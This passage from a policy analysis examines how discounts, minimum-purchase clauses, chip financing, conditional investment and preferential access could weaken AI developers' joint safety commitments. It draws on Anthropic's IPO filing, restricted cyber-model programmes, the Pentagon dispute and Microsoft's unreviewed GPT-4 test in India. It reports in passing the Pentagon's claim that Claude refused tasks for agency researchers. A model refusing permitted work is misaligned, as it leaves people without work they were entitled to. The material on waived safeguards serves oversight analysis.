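| 10% | $74.0m | 26% |

The three higher rates come from a real case. Mint's *Anthropic offers Blackstone double-digit yield in chip-financing deal*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic offered the investment firm Blackstone a 10 per cent coupon on junior debt, which ranks behind other lenders' claims. Borrowers with similar ratings were paying about 7 per cent in the public bond market, and Anthropic itself had paid 8.5 per cent four months earlier. Part of the gap may compensate lenders for what they don't know about the company. Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say* reports that some lenders turned down an earlier deal because they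 hadn't seen the company's finances in detail. The right comparison is a loan to the same borrower, with the same security, on the date of the contract. If nobody can find one, reporting a range is better than choosing the rate that gives the largest discount.

Estimating the market price of the compute requires the same care. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on compute under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company told investors this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year commitments. An investigator who compared a seven-year contract with the short-term price would find a big discount, but it would only reflect the buyer's longer commitment.

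The last step is to run the calculation twice, first assuming that the developer keeps its safety promise and then assuming that it breaks it. Suppose the 6 per cent rate applied only to compute used before June, and a developer that waited until July had to pay the market rate. Waiting would then cost $90 million, compared with $74 million for not waiting. The $16 million difference is the figure to use in the test.

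### What each kind of term can do

| Term | How it could offset the cost of a commitment | How it could reward a breach | Ordinary business reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Cuts other bills while the developer holds back | Applies only to orders or releases before a date that falls within a slowdown | Large, predictable orders cost less to serve |
| Cloud credits | Pay for permitted research during a pause | Expire before the pause ends | A customer that starts on one cloud often stays |
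| Minimum purchase | Supplier quietly forgives a shortfall | Developer pays for idle compute unless it trains | Supplier wants assured income before it builds a data centre |
| Revenue sharing | Partner takes a smaller cut while new models are late | Partner's cut falls if a new model arrives by a set date | Partner finds customers and bills them |
| Supplier loan or guarantee | Postpones bills or makes borrowing cheaper | Terms worsen if growth stalls | A strong seller can borrow more cheaply than its customer and wants the sale |
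| Share purchase | Overpayment returns part of the price of compute | Investor buys only after a release | Supplier wants a stake in a growing customer |
| Milestone financing | A milestone for finished safety tests would help pay for a delay | Money arrives only at a revenue, capacity or capability target | Investor limits its losses if the company falls behind |

A term can have a genuine business reason and still weaken a commitment.

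### The first large partnerships

Several of these terms appeared in the earliest big deals between cloud companies and AI developers. In January 2024 the FTC used its power to order companies to hand over information, under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, to study three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Its staff published their report a year later. The partnerships involved more than $20 billion of cumulative investment and substantial non-monetary exchanges. The cloud companies received shares, certain revenue-sharing rights, and varying degrees of consultation, control or exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud.

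Tom's Hardware's *The FTC is concerned about Big Tech-AI startup partnerships* uses the term "circular spending" for investing in a company that spends the money on the investor's own services. Suppose a cloud provider invests $1 billion and the developer must spend $800 million of it on that provider's compute. If the compute is fairly priced, the developer has received $1 billion of value for its shares. If the provider charges twice the going rate, the $800 million buys compute worth only $400 million, and the investment is worth $600 million. Circular spending can therefore hide a surcharge as easily as a subsidy, and the size of the investment doesn't show which it is.

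The FTC staff were looking for harm to competition and did not ask whether any term threatened a safety promise. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, warned in its announcement that such partnerships can create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key inputs and reveal sensitive information. Lock-in also matters for safety commitments, because a developer that would need many months to move to another cloud is poorly placed to refuse when its provider asks for an earlier release. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, dissented from part of the report, and another commissioner joined him.

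### Minimum purchases in Anthropic's prospectus

Much more detail became public on 26 October 2026 in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. Nothing in the published terms breaches a joint commitment. The White House accord doesn't deal with prices or investment, some of the largest agreements predate it by months, and no pacing agreement exists for them to undermine. The published terms are useful here because they show what large compute, pricing and financing agreements look like, and how much of them an outsider can read.

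Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* went through the compute contracts one by one. These are the amounts as they stood in October:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2bn in rent | Five-year leases | No, except on default |
| Google | At least $114.5bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a material breach and fails to fix it |
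| Amazon | At least $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits such a breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only for such a breach, or for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery |
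| Lambda | About $41.3bn | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda does not secure its building in time |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20bn | From 2027 | Only if AMD commits a material breach and fails to fix it |

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes a draft, seen by Reuters, in which Anthropic wrote, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." The Amazon contract has a similar clause, which Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* calls a true-up. Anthropic owes Amazon at least the minimum, even if it uses less of Amazon's cloud.

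A minimum-purchase clause can increase what a developer gains by breaking a pause. Suppose a training run would use $300 million of compute and bring in $400 million. If the developer pays only for the compute it uses, it gains $100 million by starting the run early. If it has to pay for the compute anyway and has no other use for it, it gains $400 million. The clause can have this effect even though it does not benefit the developer.

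Spread evenly over the contract, Google's current minimum comes to roughly $1.4 billion a month, so Anthropic would owe about $8.3 billion if it used nothing for six months. That is an extreme case, because a pacing agreement would probably limit training but leave the developer free to serve customers. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that customer demand exceeds its available compute. As long as that's true, Anthropic could sell much of the compute that a pause freed up. The pressure would be stronger if demand weakened, because the minimums would stay the same while customers left. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many customers can cut their use or end their contracts with little or no notice.

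Anthropic has tried to reduce that mismatch by offering customers lower prices per token (the small chunk of text by which developers sell model use) if they commit to a fixed minimum spend over several years. The discount has a plain business reason, but an investigator would still want to know whether any of those contracts requires the developer to supply a better model by a certain date.

A hidden concession on a minimum purchase would most likely be a side letter that forgives the shortfall. If a supplier forgave one developer's shortfall during a joint slowdown, that developer would bear less of the slowdown's cost than its rivals. If the supplier did so only if training resumed by March, before the slowdown ended, the developer would be rewarded for breaking its commitment. The main contract would not show either arrangement because it would still contain the full minimum.

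The figures also change quickly. Google's minimum was $111.1 billion in the draft that Reuters saw in late September and $114.5 billion in the October filing. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) raised it to about $121.3 billion. Rijo reports that the amendment also disclosed $895.4 billion in total purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, a figure the October version had left blank. Anyone comparing a contract with a safety promise has to use the version in force when the promise was made, and then check for later changes.

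### Chip rent that becomes debt

Broadcom supplies Anthropic with chips and has also agreed to finance its lease payments. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes the contract, which took effect on 31 March 2026. Anthropic can issue Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes instead of paying cash for the quarterly fees it owes under a separate equipment lease. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and the interest is added to the principal each quarter, as in the invented example.

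The published numbers don't establish that this is a subsidy, though it looks like one because a customer that pays in notes keeps its cash. If the notes ran for five years, paying $100 million of rent with them would have a present cost of about $95 million at a market rate of 10 per cent, $102 million at 8.5 per cent and $110 million at 7 per cent. The 8.5 per cent deal is the closest in date to the Broadcom contract, and compared with that deal Anthropic is paying slightly more than the market rate. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares. Lenders normally accept a lower interest rate for that right, so the true cost to Anthropic is higher than the interest alone.

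The option to borrow is valuable in itself. Anthropic fixed the 9 per cent rate in March, and by October it was offering 10 per cent elsewhere. A developer with a reserved credit line could keep renting chips through a slowdown that left a rival short of cash. Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* adds that Anthropic does not expect to sell any of the notes before its share offering, so at that point it had only the option to borrow.

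A lender's terms can also penalise delay. Over five years, a $100 million note grows to $156 million at 9 per cent and to $190 million at 13 per cent. If a slowdown cut a developer's income and triggered the higher rate, the developer would owe more interest as well as losing sales. Reuters also reports that certain defaults could make much of the lease debt due at once while limiting use of the notes to pay it. These are normal protections for a lender with $42 billion at stake, but they matter to a safety commitment if keeping it would make a default more likely. Judging that requires the exact default conditions and the company's cash forecast.

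Guarantees need a separate line in the calculation. On the day Anthropic filed its prospectus, Broadcom announced in *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) that a new company would borrow money to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom promised to support the chips' residual value, for an amount equal to the senior part of the debt, which Mint had earlier put at about $42 billion. If a guarantee lowered the interest on $42 billion by two percentage points (an invented figure), it would save $840 million a year without the guarantor paying the developer anything. Analysts should check whether this arrangement overlaps with the $42 billion of notes before adding the two together, because the amounts match and Reuters reports that Broadcom may name another company to provide the note financing.

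Reuters gives the ordinary business reason for these arrangements. Nvidia has used its financial strength for years to help customers buy its chips, and an analyst told Reuters that Broadcom now has to do the same. Broadcom expects about $115 billion of revenue from AI chips in its 2027 financial year, and Anthropic should be its largest compute customer. Anthropic warned investors of "potential conflicts of interest" in having one company as both hardware supplier and financing partner.

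### Investments with conditions

Google and Amazon have agreed to fund Anthropic in stages. According to Rijo's account of the contracts, Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each released when Anthropic reaches a set level of computing capacity. Expansión's *¿El fin del dominio de OpenAI?* (2026) said in April that Google's $30 billion depended on milestones in the development of Anthropic's models as well as in its infrastructure, but Rijo's version is the better guide because he worked from the filed contracts. The difference matters because a target for model performance would pay a developer directly for advancing capabilities, which a pacing agreement would limit, whereas a company can often raise its revenue by selling more of a model it already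 has.

The effect of a revenue target depends on how far the company is from meeting it. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion in a year. It would already have met a target of $15 billion a quarter, which could no longer influence its decisions. It might not reach $40 billion a quarter without new models, in which case funding tied to that target would give it a reason to release them sooner. The actual targets are not public, so an outsider can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

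A capacity milestone rewards a developer for bringing more chips into use, whatever it uses them for. A limit on training would still let the developer use them to serve customers, but one can't assume that most of the extra capacity would go to that. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use.

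The value of conditional funding is easy to overstate. If an investor lends $10 billion for five years at 6 per cent when the market rate is 10 per cent, the one-off gain to enter in the test is about $1.8 billion, not $10 billion, because the developer has to repay the loan. For a developer that was about to run out of cash and couldn't borrow elsewhere, the benefit might be the company's survival. Anthropic doesn't appear to be in that position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it has $131 billion on hand. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) adds that it could choose to borrow another $77 billion through convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google.

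With share purchases, the price matters more than the amount. Under an agreement from March, Google's parent company, Alphabet, could buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the public offering, at the public price. That leaves little room for a disguised gift, because every other investor pays the same. AMD's arrangement is harder to assess. CNA reports that AMD committed to buy up to $5 billion of shares and to supply compute expected to exceed $20 billion. If a supplier in such a deal paid 10 per cent more than the shares were worth, the excess would be about $450 million, equivalent to a discount of just over 2 per cent on a $20 billion order. Ruling that out would require the date and price of the share purchase, and a valuation from investors who sell nothing to the company.

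More suppliers have since become shareholders. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, which cites the news site TechCrunch, lists AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners as buyers of $26 billion of shares in a private sale. Google and Nvidia account for $10 billion each. According to the prospectus, strategic business partners are the main holders of Anthropic's Class N shares, which carry no vote. The lack of a vote limits these partners' formal control but doesn't change the value of a cheap loan or the effect of a deadline.

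Press summaries of these stakes disagree. NDTV Profit reports a 12 per cent cap on Amazon's ownership and $13 billion invested. Sostav puts Amazon's stake at 14.7 per cent after the offering. *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times, puts Amazon's investment at about $18 billion. The terms may have changed, or the reports may count convertible notes differently. An investigator should check the contract to settle such differences before calculating anything.

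### Who can see the prices

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three largest cloud companies, also sell Anthropic's models. A customer buys access to Claude through its existing cloud account, and the cloud provider keeps a fee and passes on the rest. In 2025 Amazon and Google handled 47 per cent of Anthropic's sales and kept about 16 cents of every dollar, according to an analysis in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). In the first half of 2026 the three companies handled 48 per cent, or about $7.8 billion.

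On sales of that size, each cent per dollar that a cloud company cut from its fee would be worth about $78 million in half a year. A secret cut could therefore make a large difference to a developer without changing the price of compute. Fees can also rise. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's payments to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of one year and the first half of the next, which equals about 35 cents per dollar of its sales through the three clouds. Other partners may have received some of that money, and the older figure may not count the same fees, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the terms changed.

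Anthropic cautions investors that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". They are also its competitors. If Anthropic gave a customer a concession through Google's cloud, it might be visible to Google, which has also signed the accord, but not to OpenAI or Meta. Google could notice a breach early, but it would have reasons to keep quiet, since it owns Anthropic shares and earns fees from its sales. It might also use what it saw to compete harder. One signatory's access to another's prices is therefore a poor substitute for a check on behalf of all signatories.

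### What the black marks cover

The prospectus came with 33 exhibits, many of them contracts, and Rijo found large parts of the commercial agreements blacked out. Each gap contains the symbol "[***]" and a reference to Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what companies must disclose. It lets a company leave out information that it treats as private or confidential and that is not material. The withheld items include:

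- the price of each pod, a group of chips sold as a unit;
- the revenue targets attached to Google's funding;
- the units of capacity attached to Amazon's funding;
- several of the prices at which notes convert into shares.

Readers need these numbers to calculate an effective price. Because the pod price is missing, they can't tell whether Anthropic pays more or less than other buyers. They also can't value a lender's right to shares without a conversion price, or work out what the loan really costs.

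As with confidential contracts in general, the redactions are no sign of wrongdoing, and SEC staff can ask for an unredacted copy.

A company can follow the rule and still leave out the one term that its fellow signatories to a safety commitment need, because the rule protects investors. In securities law, information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The $90 million subsidy in the earlier invented cloud deal would be about 0.01 per cent of Anthropic's total commitments, and few investors would care about it. But the date the subsidy expired could matter more than anything else in the filing to another developer deciding whether to hold back a training run.

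The filing still helps other developers, who before October could not have known from an official document that Google's funding could depend on revenue. They can now ask Anthropic whether it could keep to a proposed slowdown and still meet the revenue target, and Anthropic could answer yes or no without revealing the figure. Most developers have published nothing comparable, although SpaceX's prospectus had already revealed one of Anthropic's compute contracts.

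### A large discount in plain sight

The biggest percentage discounts in the industry are public. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the US government, announced that federal agencies could buy a business version of ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year. Within a week, Anthropic offered Claude to the government for $1, and later that month Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency. For an agency with 10,000 users and an invented normal price of $20 per user per month, a $1 deal would cut the annual bill from $2.4 million to $1.

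Measured by effective price, these offers are far more generous than the $26 million discount in the first example, but they were not hidden. Rivals saw the prices and responded within days, much as Stigler's theory of open price cuts predicts. The companies also had an ordinary reason to make the offers, since employees who get used to a product may persuade their agency to pay for it later.

An offer with a public price can still have hidden conditions, such as a private promise by the agency to review the developer's models less strictly, or an unpublished safeguard waiver. There is no public evidence of such a condition in these offers. To check for one, an investigator would compare the signed agreement with the announcement and look at what the agency did for the developer afterwards.

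## Checking preferential access and relaxed safeguards

A developer can charge a customer full price and still grant a concession through preferential access, which is earlier, wider or less restricted use of a model than other customers get. Investigators can learn little about this from prices, so they have to compare the developer's promises about all customers with what one customer may do with the model and how closely the developer supervises that use.

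### Forms of preferential access

| Form | Why a customer would want it | Promise it could break |
|---|---|---|
| Early release | Weeks of use before competitors have the model | To finish testing before anyone outside uses a model |
| Higher usage limits | More work done when capacity is short | To cap use while staff look for misuse |
| Fewer restrictions | Answers to requests that the model would otherwise refuse | To apply the same safeguards to everyone |
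| Exemption from data retention or monitoring | Trade secrets and personal data stay private | To detect and investigate misuse |
| Special usage policy | Permission for a purpose that the standard terms forbid | To rule out that purpose for all customers |

Each of these can be harmless. Developers often keep customers' prompts and the model's answers for a while so that staff can investigate misuse, and a hospital may need an exemption from this because its prompts contain patients' records. But without records, nobody can check later what the customer did, so the exemption also lengthens the detection lag. It is most worrying when the customer also has a safeguard waiver, because the waiver lets the customer do more with the model and the developer has no record of it.

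Developers can also give customers money along with access. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, in April 2026, it also offered vetted security organisations $10 million in grants for using its models, according to Dataconomy (2026). The access itself is harder to value than the grants, but one can estimate what the customer would have paid for it or what the developer would have lost by refusing. If a bank would have taken its business elsewhere without a waiver, and that business brings the developer $5 million in profit, the developer gains $5 million by granting the waiver. This is the figure to use when testing whether the developer would break its promise.

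### The restricted programmes of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5 as Fable 5 "with the safeguards lifted in some areas". Anyone can use Fable 5, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the system passes requests about certain matters in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic runs in collaboration with the US government. The September versions kept this arrangement. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and that only certain US organisations can use it.

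By Anthropic's count, Fable's safeguards activate in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, sometimes in response to harmless requests. That average probably understates the exemption's value to a security company, because its staff may ask about software vulnerabilities all day, while most users rarely do.

OpenAI restricted certain features of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI planned to offer advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first and then through Daybreak Blue, one of two tiers in its access programme for defenders. The other tier, Daybreak Red, gives partners models trained specially for security research. One of these is GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI designed to refuse fewer requests that could serve either attack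 or defence, as Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports.

| | Anthropic's Mythos models | Astra's advanced cyber features |
|---|---|---|
| Stated users | Cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers; in September, certain US organisations with approved cybersecurity or life sciences work | People and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, including the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme |
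| Stated plan for expansion | A broader trusted access programme | Daybreak Blue |
| Information about participants | Around 50 organisations in April, according to Dataconomy | General description only; OpenAI declined to name the organisations |

Fortune (2026) is the source for the description of Astra's testers and for OpenAI's refusal to name them. OpenAI names Daybreak partners on its partner page, including the internet company Akamai, but being a partner doesn't show that a company tested Astra.

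OpenAI has published more about how it selects Daybreak users, listing identity and trust verification, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. For an earlier programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI asked organisations to describe their defensive work, limited access to approved internal users, and barred organisations from using that access for products that served their own customers. But Daybreak partners can build OpenAI's cyber models into products for customers, so an investigator who found such a product would need to know which programme its maker had joined before calling it a breach of the rules.

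Both companies announced that some customers would get fewer restrictions, so the programmes aren't hidden concessions, and the White House accord doesn't forbid them. A developer could still make a hidden concession by admitting a customer that didn't qualify, or by giving a qualified one terms beyond the announced programme. The announcements describe groups of users, so an outsider can't learn from them what any one participant pays, exactly which safeguards the developer has lifted for it, or when its access ends.

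The developer also has a commercial interest in approving applicants. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A criterion such as strengthening the wider ecosystem is broad enough to admit almost any large technology company. It would help to know how many applicants OpenAI has refused, and whether it has approved large customers more often than small ones with the same need.

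### The case for giving some customers more

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) proposes to equip trusted defenders first, mainly because of timing. It predicts that attackers will increasingly use AI to work at unprecedented speed and scale. The same capability can find a flaw for a defender to repair or an attacker to exploit, so if defenders get it a month earlier, they may repair the flaw before attackers can use it.

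Uniform safeguards also burden defenders more than other users. Many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A developer that starts with a small group can also watch how the model performs before giving more people access, as OpenAI told Fortune it would do with Astra.

Keeping that group small reduces the chance that a participant will lose control of its access, for example through a stolen password. Suppose each participant had a 1 per cent chance of this per year, an invented rate. With 50 independent participants, the chance that at least one would lose control in a given year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. Monitoring therefore matters more for these customers than for ordinary ones, and exempting them from it is harder to justify.

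The argument from timing supports a head start only while attackers lack similar tools. Once attackers have them, every defender needs access, and a programme that still admits only a few favoured organisations is protecting their commercial advantage. Restricting Mythos 5.1 to certain US organisations also leaves out foreign hospitals and power companies that face the same attackers.

Because a list of participants would show attackers whose accounts to steal, security may justify keeping the names from the public, but not from an evaluator who has agreed to confidentiality.

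### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A customer may openly ask for fewer restrictions and penalise a developer that refuses. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Talks over the military's use of Claude collapsed the following winter. On 3 March 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, used two laws to bar Anthropic's products from the supply chain for his department's contracts, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

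The court rulings are public, but press reports of what each side demanded in the talks rely largely on the two sides' own accounts. According to those accounts, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, has described much wider restrictions. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes him complaining in a CNBC interview on 20 November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Both accounts could be accurate if Anthropic's general terms were broad and it had offered the Pentagon exceptions to all but two of them. Checking that would require the draft contract and the usage policy in force during the talks.

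The Pentagon argues that people could die if a model refuses to cooperate during an operation. In court, according to Steptoe, it cited Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and a possible operation that Anthropic had said would break its terms of use. Anthropic later resolved the instances in which Claude had refused tasks, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. This use weakens the claim that Claude was too unreliable, although the military may have had no replacement ready.

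Anthropic argues that the law doesn't let the Pentagon treat a supplier as a security risk without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the government's reading of the law gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also says Hegseth didn't provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

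On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of the two designations and permanently barred the government from enforcing it. She found that the Pentagon had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and that this violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which the majority read as covering risks from any supplier, hostile or not. The dissenting judge thought the act required malicious intent.

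The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin found that it had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The Washington majority concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a particular contract term had prompted the order, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse thinks it will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). According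 to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the order's restrictions apply until a court or the Pentagon changes it, and contractors should treat it as an active requirement.

The White House accord doesn't restrict military uses, so Anthropic could have accepted the Pentagon's terms without breaching it. But the ruling matters to anyone drafting a stricter joint commitment. If several developers promised never to waive a particular safeguard, the Pentagon might exclude one of them for keeping that promise, on the majority's reading. A rival that secretly granted the waiver could then take over the work. In terms of the basic test, the excluded developer would earn less by complying, while the rival would earn more by cheating.

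The contract is worth only about 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter. The greater pressure on the company is that the Pentagon's other contractors may have to stop using Claude in their work for the department. A joint commitment that could conflict with a government's demands should therefore state what a signatory must do when it receives such a demand, and whom it must tell.

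OpenAI also has a military contract. To compare its position with Anthropic's, an investigator would need the full text, any amendments, and any usage policy that the contract incorporates. A public list of forbidden uses would not be enough, because a broad permission elsewhere in the contract could override it. If the Pentagon had accepted limits from one supplier that it rejected from another, the difference might indicate a concession or only different wording.

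### The GPT-4 test in India

A partner may also get early access without a formal exemption. In a 2023 reply to a UK government request, Microsoft described the Deployment Safety Board it ran jointly with OpenAI. The companies had established the board's processes in 2021 to review models before their first release, and Microsoft wrote that they had used them for GPT-4.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft didn't get the board's approval first. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

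Microsoft at first denied this. Its spokesman Frank Shaw said in the original version of the article, which the NZ Herald carried, that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft reversed its position after publication. In the updated article, reposted by JL (2024), Shaw admitted that Bing had run "a small flight" (a limited trial on some users) in which some of the results came from an early form of what became GPT-4. He added that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though it approved them later.

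Shaw's statement settles that an early version of an unreleased model reached users before the joint board had reviewed it, because Microsoft had every reason to keep denying this if it could. The statement doesn't cover the claim that the board ignored warnings, so that claim still rests on Kokotajlo's account.

Later accounts differ over who was responsible. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation, according to which OpenAI had advised against the test. But Courthouse News reports that Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in May 2026 that the launch showed OpenAI failing to uphold its own safety processes.

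The board was an arrangement between a developer and its main investor, and nobody has shown that Microsoft gave anything in return for skipping the review. The episode is therefore a precedent for how a safeguard can lapse, but not a proven hidden concession. The lapse also took a long time to come to light. Semafor noted in February 2023 that Microsoft hadn't initially revealed its Indian tests, but there was no public confirmation that they had involved an unreviewed model until June 2024, at least 17 months after the tests began.

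Microsoft's 2023 statement could also be true but incomplete. The board may well have reviewed GPT-4 before its official release, while some people in India had already used an early version. An investigator should therefore ask when the board reviewed the model and when anyone outside the company first used it.

### Judging one exemption

The following steps apply to a single request for an exemption, whether the person using them is deciding on it or examining it afterwards.

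1. Find the exact promise that the exemption affects. If it allows no exceptions, the developer must refuse the request or ask the other signatories to change the promise, and nothing in the later steps can make up for this.
2. Find the eligibility rule and check that it existed before the request. A smaller customer with the same need should also qualify.
3. Identify who approved the exemption. The approver should not earn a bonus from the sale, and the approval should be in writing.
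4. Establish what replaces the missing safeguard. The replacement has to deal with the same danger. Background checks on a customer's staff, for example, do little against an outsider who steals a password.
5. Find the expiry date. The normal safeguards should return automatically on that date, and any renewal should require a new decision.
6. List who was told and what they learned, and compare that list with the people who rely on the promise.

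Written approval matters because people remember conversations differently, or misreport them. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in May 2026 that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board. This is her account, given in a lawsuit against Altman. A signed note from the lawyers would have left much less to dispute. An outside auditor can also sample such notes later.

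The steps test separately whether an exemption is dangerous and whether it is hidden, since it can be one without the other. It is dangerous if the replacement safeguard is weak, and hidden if the other signatories have not been told about it.

### Two invented requests

Suppose four developers have jointly promised to block advanced hacking requests from everyone except vetted defenders of essential services. Each exemption may last at most 90 days, and each developer must tell the others every quarter how many exemptions it has granted. One of the four developers receives two requests, one from a hospital group and one from a large software company.

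| | Hospital group | Software company |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Eight security staff want to test the group's own systems | The company wants fewer restrictions for 30,000 employees and the products it sells, with no records |
| Promise affected | The exception covers essential services | The exception doesn't cover the company |
| Eligibility rule | A year old; smaller hospitals have qualified | Sales staff invented a category called "strategic customer" |
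| Approval | Head of safety, in writing | Head of sales, on the last day of the quarter |
| Replacement safeguard | Named accounts, a written limit to the group's own systems, weekly review of the records | None |
| Expiry | Automatic after 60 days | End of a three-year contract |
| Who was told | The other developers, through the count; an evaluator can read the file | Nobody; a side letter forbids disclosure |

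The hospital group's request is defensible, but an intruder who stole one of the eight accounts might have up to a week before anyone reviewed the records. The developer could shorten that to a day if it thought the danger serious enough. The exemption would not be defensible if the hospital group had obtained it by threatening to cancel a large order, since the developer would then have a reason to overlook problems in the records.

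The developer should refuse the software company, because the promise makes no exception for it. The company's wish for privacy may be genuine, and the developer could meet it by leaving the records on the company's own systems, where an evaluator could inspect them. The normal safeguards would stay in place. Any team at the company that defends an essential service can apply separately under the same rule as the hospital.

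Suppose the software company would sign only with the waiver, and the contract is worth $60 million in profit to the developer today. In the earlier invented example, if a breach brings an additional one-off gain of that size, complying is more profitable than breaching only if the breach would be detected within five quarters, down from six. The ban on disclosure and the lack of records would also make the breach take longer to discover.

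## Detecting concessions when the terms are secret

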